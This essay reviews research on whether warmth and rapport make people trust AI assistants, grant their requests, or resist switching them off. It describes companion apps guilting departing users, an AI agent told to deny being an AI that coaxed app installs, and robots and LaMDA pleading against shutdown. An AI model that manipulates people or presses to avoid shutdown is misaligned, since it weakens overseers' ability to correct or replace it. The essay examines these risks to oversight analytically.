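A warm manner makes an AI seem more human, but trust depends mainly on competence. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, mostly students, talked to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 that had been given different instructions. For about half of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence, each at three levels. Going from the lowest to the highest level of warmth raised how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points on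 a seven-point scale, while competence made no detectable difference. Trust rose by 2.3 points with competence and by 0.6 with warmth.

The other half talked to chatbots that varied in cognitive empathy, which means working out what someone is feeling, and affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling. Both made the chatbot seem more human, but only cognitive empathy raised trust.

The small effect of warmth on trust is evidence, though limited, that people believe an AI more because they like it. Nearly all of the effect came from the step between minimal and medium warmth. People trusted a very warm chatbot almost no more than a moderately warm one, which may help explain why adding emojis to an already pleasant assistant did so little in the flood experiment. Kadambi and colleagues also collected only ratings, so their participants never had to make a decision based on what the chatbot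 told them.

In a larger experiment on financial advice, the effect of seeming human depended on how much people knew about finance. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, gave 1,256 people versions of an AI adviser with different human-like features. Overall, people who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more and in turn saw less risk in following its advice. This held for people who knew little about finance, but among those who knew a lot, seeing the adviser as more human was associated with seeing more risk.

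A manager with no training in accounting might therefore be more exposed than her accountant. But the analysis starts from how human the adviser seemed to each person, which the researchers could influence but not assign. Someone who already trusted the adviser might describe it as more human for that reason. Reani and colleagues give good reasons for studying the impression instead of the design, since two people can see the same interface differently, but this choice makes the direction of cause and effect harder to establish.

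Humans had no advantage over AI in the debates or in the last of Jones and colleagues' experiments, where participants took AI advisers' advice 83% of the time and human advisers' advice 65% of the time. If seeming human were a strong reason to believe someone, the humans should have done better. The human advisers were also strangers, and presumably less fluent, so these results don't rule out an effect of perceived humanity, but they suggest that other factors can easily outweigh any such effect.

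Many critics worry more about how journalists and companies describe chatbots, for example by writing that a model "thinks", than about how chatbots behave. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such descriptions affect the views of 815 Americans. Most read several pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, edited to contain either human-like or mechanical descriptions. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on readers' views about, for instance, who is responsible when AI causes harm or whether people could lose control of it. The researchers also gave some participants articles about the dangers of AI, and these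 did change their views considerably, so the survey could detect a change.

This result is reassuring about the words used to describe AI, at least over a single sitting, but it has little bearing on the manager. Hou and colleagues did not test whether readers would believe what an AI told them, and reading that a model thinks is very different from having one ask about your son's exams. In the UK trial of adjustable warmth, a month of conversation with a warm AI made people rate AI assistants as seeming more conscious. An AI's behaviour may therefore change people's impressions even if reading a few pages of description does not.

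### Longer acquaintance

An AI can have a warm tone from its first message, but a relationship takes time. Of the experiments on belief, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a relationship. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to an AI about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had a memory of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the participant drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about them.

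People in all three groups felt closer to the AI as the week went on, and became more willing to accept and act on its advice. They also came to see it as more competent and more useful, by about as much each day as they came to feel closer to it. The greater willingness to take advice could come from feeling closer to the AI, from seeing it as more competent or useful, or from getting used to the exercise.

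The researchers might have been able to separate these explanations if personalisation had made one group feel closer to the AI than the other groups did. It didn't, although participants could tell that the personalised AIs knew more about them. The UK trial likewise found that memory did little to increase attachment. People don't seem to feel much closer to an AI because it knows more about them, at least within a few weeks.

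At first, personalisation made people less willing to take advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone before any rapport has formed. This can't be the whole explanation, because people whose AI relied on memory were also reluctant on the first day, when it had nothing to remember. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions to personalise replies may have made the AI more awkward.

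After the last conversation, participants had to name alternative uses for a household item. The AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those with a personalised AI accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. The group whose AI had a memory may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but the researchers had not planned that comparison and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran. Because everyone did the task only once, at the end of the week, the results can't show whether five days of growing closeness had made people more compliant.

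Participants also ended the week more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. In two of the three groups, they were less comfortable asking people than they had been at the start. If the same thing happens at work, a bond could affect beliefs indirectly. The manager might believe her assistant's claims no more readily than before but stop checking them with her accountant, who would have caught the mistakes.

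Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single conversation about politics with an AI shifted people's opinions by 13 points, but only 2 points of that effect remained five to ten months later. An assistant that someone uses every day can repeat its message, but nobody knows whether repetition would sustain the effect or lead people to ignore the message. The researchers also note that all their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective.

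A proper test would have people use either a warm AI or a cold one for weeks, with equal evidence of how accurate each is, and then have both AIs make the same false claim. The UK trial used much of this design, but Kirk and colleagues have not yet published its results on influence. So far, the evidence that warmth barely affects belief covers only people who are new to an AI, though the finding may also hold for long-term users.

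### Trust ratings and decisions

If people's stated trust in an AI moved more easily than their decisions, companies could survey their staff and treat the answers as an upper limit on the AI's influence. Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Warmth raised trust ratings a little in Kadambi and colleagues' study, and in the flood experiment, changes in tone and tailoring affected people's confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their vote on the budget. This may be partly because a shift of a few points on a 100-point scale will rarely change a yes to a no.

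Other results go the opposite way, showing influence that a survey of trust would have missed almost entirely. The investors whose AI tailored its arguments changed their rankings far more often than the rest, but they rated it no higher for trustworthiness, intelligence or the quality of its advice. The investors who disagreed with the AI most at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, partly because they had the most room to move, even though they were also the most doubtful that it was right.

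The students who got no feedback show a third pattern, in which people's opinion of an AI changes but their behaviour doesn't. They noticed to some extent that the always-wrong AI made more mistakes than the always-right one. But on the final question in the first version of that experiment, they adopted the always-wrong AI's answer 89% of the time and the always-right AI's answer 90% of the time.

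Even knowledgeable or experienced people can be influenced by an AI more or less than their opinion of it would suggest. In the flood experiment, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI had less trust in the assistant's competence but were more likely to follow it. The more experienced investors thought the AI more honest and ethical than beginners did, yet felt less influenced by it. An overseer's opinion of a system therefore doesn't necessarily show how much it influences them.

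Tailoring did affect the answers to one question. When Rahman and colleagues asked people how much the AI had influenced their decision, those who had received tailored arguments gave higher answers, 5.2 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale. An organisation may therefore learn more about whether an AI is swaying its staff by asking how much it influenced particular decisions than by asking whether they trust it. Noticing the influence did not protect the investors from it, however.

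## Do people grant more requests to an AI they feel close to?

People probably do grant more requests to an AI they feel close to, at least when the favour is small, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. In experiments, people have done extra work for a computer that helped them, comforted a chatbot that blamed its mistakes on a dusty workplace, and kept talking to an AI companion that objected to their leaving. None of these studies had people get to know an AI over several weeks, aware that it was an AI, and then decide whether to give it something that mattered.

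The experiments on belief can't fill this gap, because people can grant a request out of closeness to an AI without changing their beliefs. They might act out of gratitude, sympathy, guilt or fear of spoiling a relationship that has to continue. Some of these motives require a shared past or future, but sympathy doesn't, so an AI that sounds distressed could benefit from it within minutes.

Suppose the manager expects wider access to save her £50 a month but cost her £80 a month, on average, in fraud and mistakes. She should refuse, because she expects to lose £30 a month overall. But if refusing would feel as bad as losing £40, she will agree anyway. If she expected to lose £500 a month, the same discomfort would make no difference. A bond should therefore matter most for requests that are nearly worth granting without it. The discomfort may grow with the request, since it is harder to refuse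 a friend who badly needs something, but we can't assume that a bond that gets an AI a small favour would also get it access to a bank account.

### Compliance between people

The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularised a list of principles that lead people to agree to requests. Liking, reciprocity and commitment are the most relevant to an assistant that someone uses every day. All three have experimental support, though less than you might expect given how well known they are.

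To test whether liking someone makes people more likely to grant a request, Jerry Burger and colleagues led participants to believe that they had much or little in common with a stranger, based on the adjectives each had picked to describe themselves. The stranger then asked them to read an eight-page essay and write a page of feedback. According to *The Influence of Fleeting Attraction*, 77% agreed when the stranger seemed similar to them, compared with 60% in a neutral group and 43% when the stranger seemed dissimilar. Half of the gap between the similar and dissimilar groups therefore came from people being less willing to help a stranger who seemed unlike them. The result is still striking, because sharing a few adjectives gave participants no reason to think the essay was worth reading. Surprisingly few studies test the effect of liking this directly.

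Reciprocity, the norm that people should help those who help them, is the usual explanation for the "door-in-the-face" technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets refused, and then makes a smaller one. The smaller request looks like a concession, so people feel they should concede something too. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated Cialdini's 1975 experiment on the technique with 410 people in Cologne and found almost the same pattern, as they report in *do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Theirs is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*.

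However, a 2012 meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that the technique makes people more likely to agree but has no reliable effect on whether they then do what they agreed to. Burger and colleagues found in 1997 that the urge to return a favour weakens considerably within a week. This would limit an assistant less than a stranger who does a single favour, because the assistant does new ones every day.

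People who have agreed to a small request are somewhat more likely to agree to a bigger one, which psychologists call the "foot-in-the-door" effect. The average correlation in meta-analyses is about 0.15 to 0.17, which explains only 2% to 3% of the variation in compliance, and many individual studies found no effect or the opposite effect. Still, an AI agent could easily ask for access to someone's calendar first, then their inbox, and then their payments.

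### Returning favours to a computer

*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether people return help they get from a computer. A computer ran what looked like a web search for each of 76 participants, giving half of them very useful information and the rest mediocre results. Participants could then help a computer by comparing colours on its screen, supposedly to teach it how humans see them. Half did this on the computer they had just used and half on another, identical one.

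People who had received useful information from a computer did an average of 11.0 comparisons for that computer and 5.9 for the other one. They also made fewer mistakes for the computer that had helped them. People given mediocre information did worse work for the computer that gave it, as if in retaliation.

Few later experiments come as close to the manager's situation, where a familiar system and a new one make the same request. The computer's track record can hardly justify the difference, because people don't need to trust a computer to tell it how a colour looks. But the favour took only about 44 extra seconds, and each group had just 19 people.

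Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, tried to replicate the result with 54 students. They found no relationship between how helpful the computer had been and how many favours the students did for it. This casts some doubt on the original finding, but all the students did favours for the computer they had already worked with, so the study couldn't test whether people do more favours for a familiar computer than for an identical one they hadn't used. The researchers also excluded seven students who had done exceptionally many favours, which could have hidden an effect.

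Heyselaar (2023) raises a broader challenge in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar directly replicated the original study behind the theory and found that people no longer treat desktop computers as if they were human. The theory may hold only for emerging technology, in which case people's sense of obligation to AI assistants could fade as assistants become ordinary. But AI assistants can ask users about their lives, which desktop computers in the 1990s didn't do, so the sense of obligation might last.

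### A week of friendship with a hidden AI

Romance-baiting scams rely heavily on the idea that people will do more for someone they feel close to. Scammers befriend people online for weeks or months, then steer them into fake investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficking victims forced to work for the gangs. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found and befriended targets. They then handed each target to a senior specialist who took the money, so one person can exploit trust that another person built.

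The gangs evidently think rapport is worth a great deal of labour. But they also drop anyone who replies rarely or keeps expressing doubts, so the people who remain might have been unusually likely to comply even without months of friendship.

Gressel and colleagues then ran a harmless version of the scam. For seven days, 22 people, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and told to deny being an AI. Both partners followed a similar plan for building trust, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. People reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human (p = 0.004), and 46% installed the app when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human did.

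More people complied with the AI's request than with the human's, but closeness may not be the reason. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, each under a different pretext, so people may just have found the productivity app more useful. Everyone who received the request had already had a week of rapport, so we don't know how many would have installed either app for a stranger. Gressel and colleagues also don't report whether the people who trusted the AI most were the ones who installed its app.

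The percentages correspond to about ten people who installed the AI's app and about four who installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it. On a standard exact test for paired results, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

The finding about trust is better supported. The AI's clearest advantage was in emotional trust and felt connection, while its advantage in perceived reliability was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). This is consistent with people bonding with the AI, not just finding it dependable. The advantage may come partly from the AI being more attentive. The human partners were university staff who chatted as part of their normal work, and participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI.

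Participants thought they were making a human friend, and one wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". The manager knows her assistant is an AI, and Kleinert and colleagues found that people feel less close to a partner labelled as an AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what a fraudster could do with an AI than about what an assistant could get from the person it works for.

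### Sympathy for a chatbot

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, told all 244 participants that they would be working with an AI. Each participant labelled 20 images with a chatbot that suggested the right answer for the first 12 and the wrong answer for the last eight. The chatbot then apologised and blamed poor cooling, dust and long hours. For some participants it was called "Jamie" and had a human silhouette as its picture, and for others it was called "AI-Bot-002" and had a robot. It either described its problems factually or expressed sadness and self-blame, and it either used emojis or didn't.

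When the chatbot used emotional language, people's stated willingness to help it (for instance, by correcting a wrong label) rose from 3.8 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Both versions blamed the same working conditions, so the chatbot's wording must have caused the increase. A person judging the request neutrally would have ignored the difference in wording.

The human name and picture had no detectable overall effect on willingness to help, although Li and colleagues' analysis suggests that they had a small indirect effect by increasing empathy. Empathy also accounted statistically for the effect of emotional language. The evidence for empathy's role is weaker than the evidence that emotional language had an effect, because participants rated their empathy and their willingness to help in the same survey, and a generally kind person would rate both highly.

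Li and colleagues scored how much comfort people offered in their messages to the chatbot. A human identity, emotional language and emojis each increased it, but the amounts were modest. When the paper's logarithms are converted back to the original nine-point scale, emotional language raised the typical score from about 2.2 to 3.0, and scores of up to 3 mean no emotional support. The chatbot with all three features reached only about 4.4, which corresponds to limited sympathy.

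People didn't need to believe that the chatbot had feelings to want to comfort it, and one participant who did so wrote, "I know it can't really feel emotions". Others refused because it was only a program. Participants gave up nothing by sending a kind message and little by ticking a box about future help, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond if a chatbot pleaded not to be switched off.

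*Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), however, reports that relational talk backfires in commercial interactions. In its scenarios, an AI representative chats about the flu season before helping with something like an online order. A manager might welcome a question about her family from her own assistant but find the same question irritating from a supplier's chatbot.

### Requests to stay

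Companion apps often ask users to stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps, each after only four exchanges. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37% of the time on average (43% in an earlier version of the paper), ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Their replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Some replies described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, never used any of these tactics.

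De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who got a friendly farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages, compared with 3.60 when Jessie replied that it wanted "to say one more thing". The paper reports a rise in engagement of up to 14-fold, although these two averages imply nearly 16-fold. The other tactics also raised the average, to between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

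Affection doesn't seem to explain this. Curiosity explained part of the teaser's effect. With every tactic, anger explained some of the extra messages, as people stayed to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra messages. The least effective message was the neediest one, in which Jessie claimed to exist only for the user and begged them not to leave.

In another experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. An AI can therefore keep people talking without much rapport. But neither conversation was long enough to create attachment, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt might matter more in a longer relationship.

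Many people were also just being polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In 75% of them people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were courteous about it. One person reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Some of the extra messages were also ordinary conversation, because a promise to say one more thing invites a reply and "take care" doesn't. Answering "Sure what is it?" is a very mild form of compliance.

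When other participants read these exchanges, the needy and coercive replies made them much more inclined to stop using the app. The teaser, which was the most effective tactic, made them no more inclined to stop than a plain goodbye did, even though they recognised it as manipulative too. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations might therefore never notice a problem.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports a gentler kind of pressure in its interviews with companion users. Their companions ended each turn with another question, and one asked a user leaving for school to tell it about his day that evening. These users had ongoing relationships with their companions, unlike the participants who met Jessie for 15 minutes. But interviews can't show how much longer the users stayed because of the questions, or whether they would have stayed as long for an AI they had just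 met.

### Requests for personal data

Questions from a chatbot can also draw out personal information, which people can regret giving away. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment with chatbots that tried to collect it. With the two most successful versions, 39 of 40 people and 40 of 43 people disclosed some, compared with 12 of 50 people who were given a plain form. People also gave the chatbots much more detailed answers.

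The researchers tested the form in a separate experiment and compared it only with the chatbots that had worked best, so the gap probably overstates a typical chatbot's advantage. Conversation itself may also matter more here than any bond. A chatbot can react to an answer and ask again, which a form can't, whether or not people feel close to it. In the UK trial of adjustable warmth, a warmer AI barely affected how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts.

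Rapport may still make people less likely to object. In *Power of Words* (2025), chatbots used communication strategies to elicit private information. Users trusted those that used social influence about as much as an ordinary chatbot and were about as satisfied with them. They described the chatbots as friendly and empathetic. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Zhan and colleagues, whose participants found chatbots' requests for personal data excessive even when the chatbots used such strategies. A principal who refuses only after feeling uncomfortable may therefore refuse too late. This matters more when the data belong to someone else, as much of the manager's inbox does.

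### The missing experiment

People may become more careful when a request has real consequences. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a real donation decision with an AI or a human adviser. Participants judged the AI to be more trustworthy and more convincing, but neither adviser changed what people decided, compared with no advice. The AI fundraiser in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment did increase donations, perhaps because that was its goal.

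In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who use AI agents said their permission decisions depended on the scope and risk of an action, the task and the environment. How closely they monitored an agent also depended on how much they trusted it, how tired they were and how much time they had. A bond might therefore weaken oversight mainly by leading people to skip checks, even if they remain strict about permissions. People may also misjudge their own motives, and few professionals would volunteer that liking an agent influenced the access they gave it.

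A direct test would need people who know they are dealing with an AI, enough time to form a real bond with it, a request that carries some risk for them, and a comparison group without the bond. Existing studies meet some of these requirements. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) takes participants through a simulated day in which an assistant carries out 18 actions, such as sorting their inbox and finishing their travel plans, under different permission rules. But the groups differ only in those rules, and the instructions compare the job to "supervising a new assistant", so participants have no relationship with the assistant yet.

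Researchers could compare warm and cold AIs over a month, as in the study needed to test belief, but end with a request for wider access instead of a false claim. The request would come from either the participant's own assistant or an unfamiliar one, and all participants would see the same logs. If participants also estimated the risk before deciding, the researchers could tell whether a bond made the request seem safer or only made it harder to refuse. Ideally, a mistake would harm someone other than the participant, because people in charge of AIs often decide on behalf of others.

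A month is a realistic length for a study. In an early thesis on computer agents that build relationships, Bickmore designed one to support people through a month-long exercise programme. But exercise benefits the people who do it, and they may already want to do it. The UK trial's unpublished donation results should be a closer test of whether people grant an AI's requests, since they involve real money. Even so, someone who gives £2 to charity after talking to a friendly AI might still refuse to give it access to their bank account.

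## Will people refuse to switch off or replace an AI they care about?

A request to stay switched on is easier to grant than a request for a bank account, because people often give nothing up by granting it. In two experiments, about a third of people left a robot on after it said it was afraid. Users also protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which many of them had grown fond of, and the company brought it back for another six months. But fondness explains less of this than one might expect. In the one experiment that varied both a robot's plea and its friendliness, only the plea had a clear effect, and many of the GPT-4o protesters had practical complaints.

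Formal work on shutdown, such as the off-switch game, is mostly about whether an AI would let a person switch it off, but it matters just as much whether the person would want to.

### Robots that ask to stay on

Nobody refused in an early experiment that asked people to switch off a robot. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with a small robot called iCat. The robot made either clever or poor suggestions and was either polite or pushy. Participants knew they would have to switch it off afterwards and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told them to do it, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

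All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average with the clever, polite robot and 11.8 seconds with the poor, pushy one. Each group had only eight to eleven people, and a delay could reflect curiosity about what the robot would say next as easily as sympathy. For most purposes, a half-minute delay before an overseer switches off an AI makes no difference.

Every robot in that experiment begged, so the experiment couldn't show what difference begging makes. Horstmann and colleagues added a comparison in which the robot stayed silent instead of begging. They had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao joked and talked about itself with some people, once claiming to have eaten a pizza as big as it was,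 and just recorded the answers of the others. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot throughout.

Participants then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao responded to 43 of them with "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection.

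Ten minutes of friendliness had no significant effect on whether people switched the robot off (p = 0.24). The experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect, but among people who heard the robot's plea, fewer left the friendly one on. According to The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018), more than a third of the 22 people who heard the plea from the businesslike robot left it on. That leaves at most five of the 21 who heard it from the friendly one.

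Among people who switched the robot off, those who heard the businesslike robot plead also hesitated longest. They took 14 seconds on average, compared with 6 for the friendly robot that pleaded and 4 or 5 for the robots that didn't plead. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden outburst from such an impersonal machine confused people. Times in this group varied greatly, so a few very slow participants may account for much of the difference.

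The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said the choice was theirs, two wondered whether it would continue the conversation, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection. One participant mentioned enjoying its company: "it was fun to interact with him, therefore I would have felt guilty".

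Liking seems to have affected how people felt more than what they did. People liked the friendly robot better, and this predicted more stress after the decision but not longer hesitation.

Some people leave Nao on even when the experimenter has told them to turn it off, rather than making that optional. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 students in Hungary at the outset to turn Nao off when they finished a task. When they were about to, it asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. The researchers recorded 35 of them (33%) as leaving it on. People who had supervised the robot during the task left it on about as often as people who had worked with it as an equal, but among those who turned it off, supervisors did so faster. People with a more positive attitude to robots were more likely to leave it on.

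Participants could also tell the experimenter that they didn't know what to do, so the 33% recorded as leaving the robot on may include some who were only asking for guidance. The experiment also had no silent robot for comparison. Even so, chance can't explain the contrast with the earlier experiment. If a third of Bartneck and colleagues' participants had been inclined to refuse, the probability that all 38 would comply would have been less than one in a million. Their experimenter gave the order immediately before the robot begged, whereas the Hungarian students heard it before the task began, and a recent order may be harder to ignore. But the two experiments also used different robots, tasks and switches.

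A machine's shutdown can feel like a death even if the machine doesn't plead to stay on. In Oberlender and Erel's *It was Tragic* (2025), 40 students turned off an industrial robot arm after sorting screws for about two minutes while it moved as if it were watching. Most described the arm as having died when all its motors stopped at once, but as having gone to sleep when it first folded itself up slowly. The experiment didn't test whether anyone would refuse to turn it off, but it suggests that designers can make a shutdown easier or harder to carry out without changing what it does to the machine.

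Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment with a language model that people have come to know. The UK trial of adjustable warmth came closest, but Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye before the servers shut down without giving them the option to keep the servers running. Leaving Nao on for a few more minutes harmed nobody, whereas an overseer usually has a reason to switch a system off, such as evidence of serious mistakes. We therefore can't infer that a third of overseers would give in to a plea.

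### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option for paying customers. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

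*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that posts under the hashtag peaked around the final retirement. Protests had delayed GPT-4o's replacement, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though by then most users no longer had the option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment, for instance by calling GPT-4o a friend or mourning it. About 13% expressed dependence on it for work, including 6% that also expressed attachment. Most posts (59%) fit none of Lai's ten categories. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so a few prolific people could have shifted these percentages considerably.

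Attachment was far more common in the 150 posts that Naito (2025) collected for *The GPT-4o Shock* in the first 48 hours. It appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, a gap Naito attributes to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. But Naito put each post in a single category and chose the more emotional one when unsure, which would have raised both attachment figures. Neither study can show what share of GPT-4o's users were attached to it, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post.

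### Attachment, lost choice and lost function

Suppose the vendor of the building manager's assistant replaces its model overnight. If she objects because the new model gets her invoices wrong, a better model would satisfy her. If she objects because nobody asked her, advance notice and a choice of models might be enough. If she objects because she misses the old assistant, she would be satisfied only by getting it back.

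The GPT-4o protesters made all of these complaints. One called the sudden loss of a creative partner "a huge blow to business". Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A third said that without GPT-4o, their companion Rui is "not Rui".

Lai argues that the loss of choice was a key catalyst that turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. Posts that mentioned this loss used the language of rights more often than other posts (28% against 15%), but they were not reliably more likely to express grief. The difference in rights language comes largely from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which also mentioned rights. The 41 posts that described the loss in milder terms were no more likely than the rest to mention rights. Saying that a company forced a change is also close to complaining about rights already, so the correlation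 is weak evidence about what caused the protests.

Wu's much larger sample covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% appealed to trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% to its style or the quality of its answers, 29% to users' rights and 28% to the lack of an equivalent replacement. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, and allowed each post up to two reasons. Wu has so far published only a limited check of the classifications, so the percentages are approximate, but they make it unlikely that a single motive dominated. Some motives are also hard to tell apart, since a person who praises GPT-4o's natural conversation may be describing a useful feature or expressing attachment to the model.

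Bringing GPT-4o back addressed all these complaints, so OpenAI's reversal doesn't show which ones persuaded the company. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to adapt and preferred the model's conversational style.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of discussions in five Reddit communities about AI companions, found that users' reactions to losing a companion depended partly on whether they saw it as separate from the technology that ran it and whether the loss seemed final. People who think a companion can move to another service have less reason to fight a shutdown. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. Lai found relatively few such attempts among the GPT-4o protesters and suggests that they saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, which would have made protest the only way to get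 it back.

Many protesters also said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems and an AI that scored the replies out of 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.7 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.8. The newer model was better at recognising a crisis (9.2 against 8.4) but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.3 against 9.7). In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis early on, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

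This doesn't prove that users imagined the change. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation, and the researchers didn't test the full GPT-5. A judge that gives a 9 for empathy almost every time might miss differences in tone that are obvious to a daily user. But if the full GPT-5 was also better at recognising a crisis, the protests delayed a change that would have made some users safer.

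The people at OpenAI who decided to restore GPT-4o didn't need to feel attached to it themselves. They had the power to retire the model, but were influenced by the attachment of customers who had no such power. Nothing about the episode suggests that GPT-4o planned this or tried to preserve itself, so an overseer who looked only for scheming by the model would have missed what made it harder to replace.

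### Believing that an AI is a person

People may also want to protect an AI because they believe its wishes matter. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing an unreleased language model called LaMDA for discriminatory language when he came to believe it was sentient. When asked about its fears, LaMDA wrote that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". Lemoine argued that Google should seek its consent before experimenting on it, published an edited transcript and invited a lawyer to represent it. Google said the evidence didn't support his belief, placed him on leave and later dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules.

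The transcript is weak evidence of sentience. Lemoine had told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, then asked whether that was true. When Nitasha Tiku, who broke the story in the Washington Post, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like one, so it acted like the robot it thought she wanted. But if LaMDA adapted its answers to what people seemed to expect, it presumably did the same with Lemoine.

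Lemoine had no authority to keep LaMDA running. But Google had asked him to look for faults in the system, and he ended up presenting LaMDA's requests to the company.

Few users go this far, but their impressions vary a great deal. *Digital Companionship* (2025) surveyed about 200 users of ChatGPT and Replika. The two groups differed by about one standard deviation in how sentient they thought their chatbot was, and the group that saw more sentience also scored higher on a measure of how morally they thought AI should be treated. People choose which chatbot to use, so the survey can't show whether companion apps create these views or attract people who already hold them. The UK trial, however, found that a month with a warmer AI slightly increased belief in AI consciousness.

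AI companies disagree about how to respond to the possibility that their models matter morally. In October 2026 Anthropic, which is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards them. *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, a Business Standard report from that month, contrasts this with the view of Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. By December he was calling the protection of model welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*. He argued that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

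That argument is about how models will behave. Suleyman's earlier essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (August 2025), predicted that AI which merely seems conscious will lead many people to campaign for its rights. He could be right on both points even if some AI systems do have welfare, because a true belief can still have dangerous effects. Researchers could also test his claim about control without settling whether AI is conscious, by training models that differ only in whether they learn that their welfare matters and comparing how they respond to being switched off.

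### Is it a mistake to hesitate?

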